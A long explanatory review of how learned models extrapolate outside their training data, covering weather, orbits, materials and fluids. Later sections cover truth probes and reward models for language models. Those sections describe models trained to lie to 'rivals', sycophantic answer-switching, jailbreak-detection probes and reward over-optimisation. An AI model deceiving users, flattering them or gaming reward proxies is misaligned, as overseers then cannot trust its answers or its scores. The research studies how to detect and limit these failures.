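The random removal rules out a shortage of data as the cause. The network trained without strong storms predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill. Once the storm's actual pressure neared 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm already stronger than this, the network predicted that it would weaken.

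In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all of the forecasts from the networks trained with strong storms showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day later than it did. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

The failure was not visible in the output, which showed an ordinary Category 3 storm, or in the usual scores. All three kinds of network in the top rows of the table did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths. Cyclones occupy only about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations, so they barely affect a global average.

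Low pressure in itself was not new to the network. Its training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so a check on the range of pressures would have passed. But these storms work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes draw it from the contrast between warm and cold air. The balance of forces also differs. Above the layer of air slowed by the ground, the wind in a tropical cyclone roughly satisfies

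g dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure at distance r from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around the storm, g is gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the terms on the right are the centrifugal and Coriolis effects. The ratio of the centrifugal term to the Coriolis term, V/(fr), is the dimensionless Rossby number. It is about 20 for a wind of 50 metres a second 50 km from the centre at latitude 20°, and about 0.4 for a wind of 25 metres a second 500 km from the centre at latitude 50°. Two storms with the same central pressure can therefore belong to different regimes.

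The networks whose training left out strong storms from only one ocean did much better there, which fits this explanation, because cyclones in the two oceans work alike. The result still surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. The western Pacific had about half of the strong storms, and the network trained without those still matched the fully trained one on three of the 13 test storms there.

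None of the networks, including those that forecast strong storms well, satisfied the balance equation within about 200 km of a storm's centre. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples caused the failure and that enforcing the balance might not have helped.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Retraining a network many times takes a lot of computation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real events beyond the range of the training data. The researchers found the most extreme temperatures and winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month, then collected later values that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

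One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by solving the equations of the atmosphere. Over the whole year, all three AI models were better than HRES on wind, and GraphCast and Fuxi were better on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days.

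The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. A forecast that stopped at the old record would behave this way, missing by five degrees when an event broke the record by five degrees. Zhang and colleagues describe an implicit, soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

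Scoring only days when a record occurred can favor a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But the AI models each give a single forecast, and Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University calls them an "older generation" (quoted in Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

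Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested newer models in October. WeatherGen (the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 each produce an ensemble of dozens of possible forecasts. The table compares them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022, for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. It also includes a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, which is closer to what weather services issue.

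| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Error of the average forecast on records | 2.8–4.1 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in the Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

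The two AI models had better Brier scores than both physics-based versions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the ECMWF ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

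Wessel and colleagues argue that much of the earlier result came from comparing different kinds of forecast. Suppose that 36, 38 and 40 °C are equally likely and the record is 39 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 38 °C, so it will never forecast a record, although one day in three will break the record. A single simulation that produces each temperature with the correct probability will give 40 °C a third of the time, so it will forecast records as often as they occur.

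This explains the missing records but not the size of the errors. If the simulation produces one of the three temperatures independently of what happens, its forecasts for the days that reach 40 °C also average 38 °C, two degrees too low, just like the network's. HRES fell short by less than the networks did, so it must have differed from them in some other way. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time, which is too often for a typical member. HRES has a finer grid than the networks, which may be part of the reason.

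The result also depends on the choice of reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis, which Wessel and colleagues used for the table, contains 795,818. Only 317,268 are in both. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead when the forecasts were judged against ERA5. The AI models did better again when the reference was readings from 5,778 weather stations, improving the score by 7 to 19 per cent, although half of the station records were still hotter than anything in the AI ensembles.

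The newest models still underestimate strong cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN located about 90 per cent of them more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

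One cause is the training data. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) points out that ERA5 averages winds over grid cells and understates the strength of real cyclones, so a network that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will understate it too. Further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which storms are stronger, did not correct this in the models that Chalumeau and colleagues tested.

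For record heat, then, learning from past weather does not inevitably produce the cap that Zhang and colleagues described. The October tests do not show whether the new models can extrapolate as far as Sun and colleagues required, because neither test withheld anything from training. A local record may also be ordinary elsewhere. An afternoon at 40 °C broke records in London but would not in Baghdad, and a network trained on the whole globe has many examples of such heat in its training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

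### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to a falling apple or a passing comet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict paths would learn anything like Newton's law.

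Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

They then trained the network further on a small number of true forces and tested its predictions for the rest. If it had already organised the paths by masses, distances and speeds, a few examples should have been enough. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the others poorly. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they took five samples of the network's predictions and used a program to search for a short formula that fit each sample. In these formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance.

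| Sample | Formula found for the strength of the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a control, they applied the same procedure to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and speeds. The formula search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

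The formulas support a weaker conclusion than that of Vafa and colleagues, who say the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. The search probably returned five unrelated formulas because the network's predictions followed no simple law, and the formulas need not correspond to anything inside the network. Those for samples 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance, and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1, while the true force in these simulations can vary by a factor of more than a billion. All five samples also came from one network.

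Another objection is that the paths contain almost no information about the force. A planet's acceleration is GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the star's mass and r the distance between them, so it doesn't depend on the planet's mass. A planet ten times heavier follows nearly the same path under ten times the force. Unlike the control method, the network did not receive the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying two true forces from each test system, which leaves only the dependence on distance to work out. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass. The network still did badly, so the missing mass cannot be the whole explanation.

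In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered this order only roughly, so that a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

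They fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The result then depended on how much of the past the network could use. With a long stretch of the orbit available, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, its internal activity came to represent the force. Newton's law needs only two positions, because over a short time step Δt

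r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt²/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the star. The restriction made the ellipse hard to fit, and left the force as the easier way to predict well. The network did not choose the more general description because it was more general; Liu and colleagues had removed the alternative. Their problem was also simpler, since GM was 1 in every simulation and there were no masses to infer. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravity from orbits with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

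The original result shows that accurate paths are poor evidence of an accurate force law. It does not necessarily show a lack of understanding, because any model can fail on a question it was not built to answer. Vafa and colleagues give a clearer example from the board game Othello. They trained a network on lists of moves, then trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept what it needed to predict the next move and dropped the rest, as an abstraction does, which becomes a problem when someone uses it for another purpose.

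It is unclear how far the result extends to larger systems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a "foundation model", a term for large models with many uses. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, giving them a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. Most of their force predictions for the other times were poor. But the researchers labelled the forces "outcomes" in the instructions without explaining what they were, so the test partly measured whether the models could infer what the numbers meant.

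### Atoms under pressure

Chemists and materials scientists use neural networks to calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms and, from that, the force on each atom. These learned potentials replace much slower calculations based on quantum mechanics. A "universal" potential is meant to work for almost any material, but most of its training examples are at or near ordinary pressure.

*Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares five published potentials at high pressure. At 25 gigapascals, about 250,000 times atmospheric pressure, the potentials agreed to within 12 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. At 150 gigapascals, slightly more than the pressure at the edge of the Earth's core, their errors were between 0.4 and 5 electronvolts per atom. For comparison, breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about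 3.6 electronvolts. The close agreement at 25 gigapascals therefore did not mean that the potentials were reliable at 150.

Training on more varied data largely fixed the errors at high pressure. De Breuck and colleagues trained a network called Tuga-FF on both ordinary and high pressures, and its error was 0.014 electronvolts per atom at ordinary pressure and 0.021 at 150 gigapascals. Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, had already traced the problem to the training data rather than the algorithms and reduced it with extra training on compressed materials. Unfamiliar molecules also raise the error. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, found that errors on them were often ten times those on familiar kinds, even for networks trained on millions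 of molecules.

A potential can also fail at a phase change. Under enough pressure, liquid hydrogen turns from a liquid of two-atom molecules into one of separate atoms. Bischoff, Jäckl and Rupp (2024), in *Hydrogen under Pressure as a Benchmark for Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, found that several leading potentials of the time did not reproduce this transition.

Instead of adding data, a designer can restrict the form of the potential. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential*, starts from an older formula in which the energy of a bond of length r is, in simplified form,

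E = A exp(−ar) − bB exp(−cr)

The first term is repulsion, the second is attraction, and A, B, a and c are constants. The value of b falls as an atom gains neighbours, because the atom then shares its bonding electrons among more of them. When pressure pushes atoms closer together than in any training example, the repulsion still rises steeply, whereas the output of an unrestricted network could take almost any value. Kohata's more elaborate version matched other learned potentials on familiar arrangements of silicon, carbon, water and small molecules, and extrapolated better to high pressures and temperatures.

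### Fluid flow and the Reynolds number

The Reynolds number can mark where a fluid's behaviour changes. It is defined as Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L its size and ν the viscosity divided by the density. It compares the fluid's tendency to keep moving with the effect of viscosity. Behind a cylinder, the flow is steady up to a Reynolds number of about 47. Above that, the cylinder sheds whirls from alternate sides and the flow oscillates. A network trained only on Reynolds numbers between 10 and 40 would have no example of an oscillating flow, and an input of 100 would not itself indicate that the flow oscillates.

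The equations do contain that information. For a flow in a plane, the local spin ω of the fluid obeys

∂ω/∂t + u·∇ω = (1/Re) ∇²ω

with u the velocity and lengths and times measured in units of L and L/U. *Differentiable Autoencoding Neural Operator for Interpretable and Integrable Latent Space Modeling* (2025) puts this equation inside a learned solver. A network compresses the flow into a smaller description, the equation moves that description forward in time, and another network expands it again. Changing the Reynolds number therefore changes the equation itself. The solver worked across a range of Reynolds numbers, but the paper says this ability depends on the flow regime. That makes sense, because the networks on either side of the equation still learned to compress and expand flows of one kind.

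The full equation can help more when the solver also uses it on the new case. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) trained networks at several Reynolds numbers and then adjusted each one to individual flows at a Reynolds number of 500. A network first trained at 100 reached an average error of 3.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for one first trained at 500 and 4.9 per cent for one with no earlier training. Training at 500 brought no advantage over training at 100 here, presumably because the adjustment used the equation for the new flow. But the adjustment requires new computation for each flow, which a learned solver is partly meant to avoid.

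*Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) notes that methods with physics built into their training mainly aim to interpolate between known cases. Physical knowledge helped Kohata's potential because the formula determines what happens when atoms get very close. The wind balance would help FourCastNet much less, because it relates a storm's wind to its pressure at one moment and doesn't determine whether the storm will strengthen.

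### Fitted parts in physics-based models

Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES does better on record-breaking weather because physical laws still hold in conditions nobody has observed. More generally, a user can check the assumptions behind a derived equation, while a fitted equation is supported only by its data. Only some parts of a weather model are derived this way. Air conserves mass, momentum and energy in any storm, but clouds and turbulence are smaller than the cells of the model's grid, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and adjust the constants to match measurements.

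These formulas can fail outside their data just as a network can. Models calculate the sea's drag on the wind using a coefficient that rises with wind speed. For a long time, modellers extended this trend from moderate winds to hurricanes. In 2003 Mark Powell and colleagues analysed readings from instruments dropped into hurricanes and found that the drag stops rising at about 33 metres a second. The conservation laws used with the formula were sound, but they gave no indication that the coefficient was wrong.

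In forecasts made three days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble also predicted only about two-thirds as many heat records as occurred in 2022. It did worse at night, when a shallow layer of cool air near the ground is hard to model. The AI models also did worse at night, but by a smaller margin. Wessel and colleagues suggest that this pattern may come from the AI models' training data, which a physics-based model had helped to produce.

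The statistical correction in their comparison is entirely fitted, yet its assumptions are easy to state. For each place and lead time, it treats the temperature as normally distributed, with

mean = a + bm + a seasonal term, variance = c + ds²

where m and s² are the mean and variance of ECMWF's forecasts, and a, b, c and d come from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed far fewer records, but it predicted about 1.4 times as many as occurred. Wessel and colleagues think a normal distribution gives too much probability to extreme heat. A forecaster could have checked that assumption against old temperature readings before using the correction.

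So how much of a model's form comes from something other than fitting matters more than whether the model was fitted. The viscosity of a gas is measured, but the equation that uses it is derived by assuming a small Knudsen number. The constants in Kohata's potential are also fitted, but within a formula that chemistry suggests. WeatherNext 2 forecast the record heat of 2022 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but its form is far more flexible, and forecasters have no condition like a small Knudsen number to check before they rely on it.

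## Concepts in language models and reward models under distribution shift

No instrument can check whether a sentence is true, a request is harmful or an answer is good, as a thermometer can check a forecast of record heat. Researchers train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to find out how the model represents such a concept. Developers train a second network to predict people's judgements so that they can reward good answers. Both methods learn from examples and can fail on text unlike those examples.

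### Reading "true" from a network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each word, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in them. To make a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, such as "A triangle has three sides" and "A triangle has four sides". The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the last word or averaged over all words. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each statement gives a list x of 8,192 numbers.

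If true and false statements give systematically different lists, a single direction w may separate them. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

w = (average x for true statements) − (average x for false statements)

To score a new statement, the probe computes w·x by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding up the results. It labels the statement true if the score is above a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. Logistic regression, a common alternative, adjusts w and the threshold together to fit the labels. Both kinds of probe are linear because the score is a weighted sum.

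Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has 0.5. A probe below 0.5 mostly ranks false statements above true ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for labeling a statement true, so a probe can keep a high AUROC on new text and still mislabel much of it because all the scores have shifted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found such a shift when it moved plain statements into a chat format, where the probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones but needed a new threshold.

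Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to detecting truth in language models in 2023. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that such probes could fail when "not" was added to a sentence. A probe that had learned to detect truth should have handled this change, so these probes had probably learned something that merely accompanied truth in their training examples.

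### Two labels that always agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to study this problem. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the language model for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the other bit. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot learn to distinguish them.

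For example, suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the bit, and the second is 3 or −3 depending on the required answer. Subtracting averages over ally conversations gives w = (2, 6). Over both kinds of conversation, the second activation averages to 0, so w = (2, 0).

| Conversation | Activations | Score, probe trained on allies | Score, probe trained on both |
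|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

Neither probe makes errors with allies. With rivals, the probe trained on allies is wrong every time, and its scores are nearly as large as they are with allies, so their size doesn't reveal the errors.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, until it answered every rival falsely. Over three training runs, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second result shows that the activations still contained the bit, although possibly only as a copy of the prompt, even though the first result alone could suggest that the model had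 learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The probes trained on both kinds had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

Training a new probe for each condition can also make a concept appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and trained a probe on the ally conversations under each. On the rival conversations, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under one other prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under all 14.

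### Where truth probes transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth transfer to others. They trained separate probes on Llama 3.3 70B for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements, such as those about triangles and bachelors, also worked on fictional statements about Frodo and the One Ring.

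Two kinds of lying were much harder to detect. In one test, the model answered a science question, then a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer asked the same question. Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on the ordinary statements had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on both. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a single direction worked for all of them, although training on one kind at a time had not found it.

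To predict these successes and failures, Ying and colleagues measured how closely two probes' directions matched, giving more weight to directions in which the activations varied most. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer. But calculating it requires a direction trained on labelled examples of the new kind, and anyone who has those can test the old probe on them directly. The measure can therefore explain why a probe failed, but users who have only unlabelled text cannot use it to predict failure.

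Transfer also depends on how developers trained the language model. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting lies told to please a user in the version of Llama 70B trained only to continue text, but 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. A probe that passed its tests on one version therefore needs testing again on another.

Another way to improve transfer is to remove misleading clues from the training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect when a small language model has answered a quiz question wrongly. If correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, a probe could learn length instead of correctness. To prevent this, the paper adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trains the probe to detect whether that word is right. Right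 and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so an answer's length gives no clue to whether the word is right.

They trained on questions from TriviaQA and tested on questions from HaluEval and PopQA. Each cell gives the AUROC of the new probe, then that of an ordinary probe trained to detect correct answers directly.

| Test questions | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
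| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| HaluEval (new) | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| PopQA (new) | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

On two of the three models, the ordinary probe did better on familiar questions and worse on new ones, as expected if it relied on clues specific to TriviaQA. The two probes also read the activations at different words, which may explain part of the difference. The best score on new questions was 0.74, which means the probe about a quarter of the time ranks an answer followed by the wrong word (such as "False" after a correct answer) above one followed by the right word.

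These probes were small neural networks, which mostly did better than linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels may have contributed to the gap, because whether the added word is right depends on the combination of the word and the answer. A weighted sum of the two can't express that combination, so a linear probe succeeds only if the language model has already computed it.

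### Harmful requests and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, and the probe transferred almost perfectly. They used about 4,000 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something like a word count.

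The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the test set. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a more elaborate method to transfer better.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rebuild a model's activations from a few active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hoped that these features would match the concepts a language model uses, in which case a probe limited to a few relevant features should have less opportunity to learn accidental correlations in its training data. But a probe using one feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

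Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. With an autoencoder adapted to chat data, using the reconstructions lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.039 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so testing only on familiar ones would have made the loss look negligible.

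Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have done better in this comparison. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers transfer better when they use only a few understandable concepts, which need not be true even if the features are right. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, replied that such a large gap implies the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection seems right about the probes limited to a few features, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the rebuilt activations, which could use all the features.

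The autoencoder also helped the plain probe. One of its features responded to question marks and revealed that only the harmless collection contained questions, so the team removed such differences before training. Otherwise the plain probe might have learned to detect punctuation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such clues, and that autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage over them. Plain probes don't always transfer this well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could detect questions that a model can answer, and both plain and autoencoder probes transferred unevenly to new datasets.

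### The same question later in a conversation

A probe can also fail within a single conversation. At Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using general yes-or-no questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer. They then put the same kinds of questions after a conversation and measured

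margin = sum over questions of (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

The margin is positive when the probe favours the right answers and negative when it favours the wrong ones.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user declares it opposite day and the model gives two absurd answers. The margin turned negative even for basic science. As in Jayabahu's game, the probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which produced a direction that gave the right answer in both situations.

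The new direction still failed in other conversations. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general science was still 95 per cent.

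The direction for truth probably kept its meaning for most statements during the conversation, while the model's activations for the disputed ones moved to the other side of it. If the direction itself had rotated, the probe should have failed on science as well. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself, but a science-fiction story changed the scores far less. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion one, so it may grow with model size, although the study used only a few conversations.

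Lu and colleagues measured such changes of role directly. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), they found an "Assistant Axis", a direction along which models drift away from their usual character in long conversations. Models drifted most when the conversation turned to their own nature or the user was emotionally vulnerable. A monitor could use movement along this axis as a sign that a truth probe was being used outside the conditions it was trained in, though a model can also take on a role in its first reply.

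### Scores for good answers

A reward model learns the concept of a good answer from comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then use the scores to improve a language model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, repeated training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

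The score is a proxy for what people want. Optimising for it too strongly can make the answers worse while their scores keep rising, an effect known as over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people to avoid the cost of collecting many human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

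They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

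The table shows one best-of-n curve calculated with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The proxy score is assumed to rise linearly, by 1.2 for each unit of d, because the measured proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line.

| Answers per request, n | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
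| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.8 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, or about 150 answers. It hardly changes near the peak, so a developer who stopped at 1,000 answers would have lost little and might not notice that the score had started to fall. By 60,000 answers, the gold score has lost a third of its gain, while the proxy score is at its highest. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the value of d where it occurs, and larger proxies had smaller values of β.

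Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

One example from the experiment also shows a limit of the method. The language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and its first ten answers included "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one that began by calling a pothole "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored that higher, at 0.55. The gold model is therefore a proxy too, and an experiment that uses it as the standard can't detect errors that both models share.

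### Over-optimisation since 2022

The effect persists in newer methods that adjust a language model directly on people's comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, presumably because length was only one of the misleading clues.

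Some reward models score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In a medical example from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores rose together until about training step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent, 44 points above the gold score, which had therefore fallen to about 28 per cent. In a science example, the gold score fell by 22 points. As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out part of the rubric during training.

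A fall is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. The study used two gold models from different families and checked them with a judge from a fourth family, which partly guards against the pothole problem.

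*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the plateau to the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, performance grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

so moving the language model further stops helping once K exceeds about log M. Making use of twice the divergence means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies very well.

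More data and larger reward models therefore help, but they are expensive. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original language model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early. It avoided some of the fall but did not raise the peak, although they warned that the result might depend on their training settings. *PIRA* (2025) describes using several reward models together as a partial protection, and notes that many of the newer remedies are complicated to apply.

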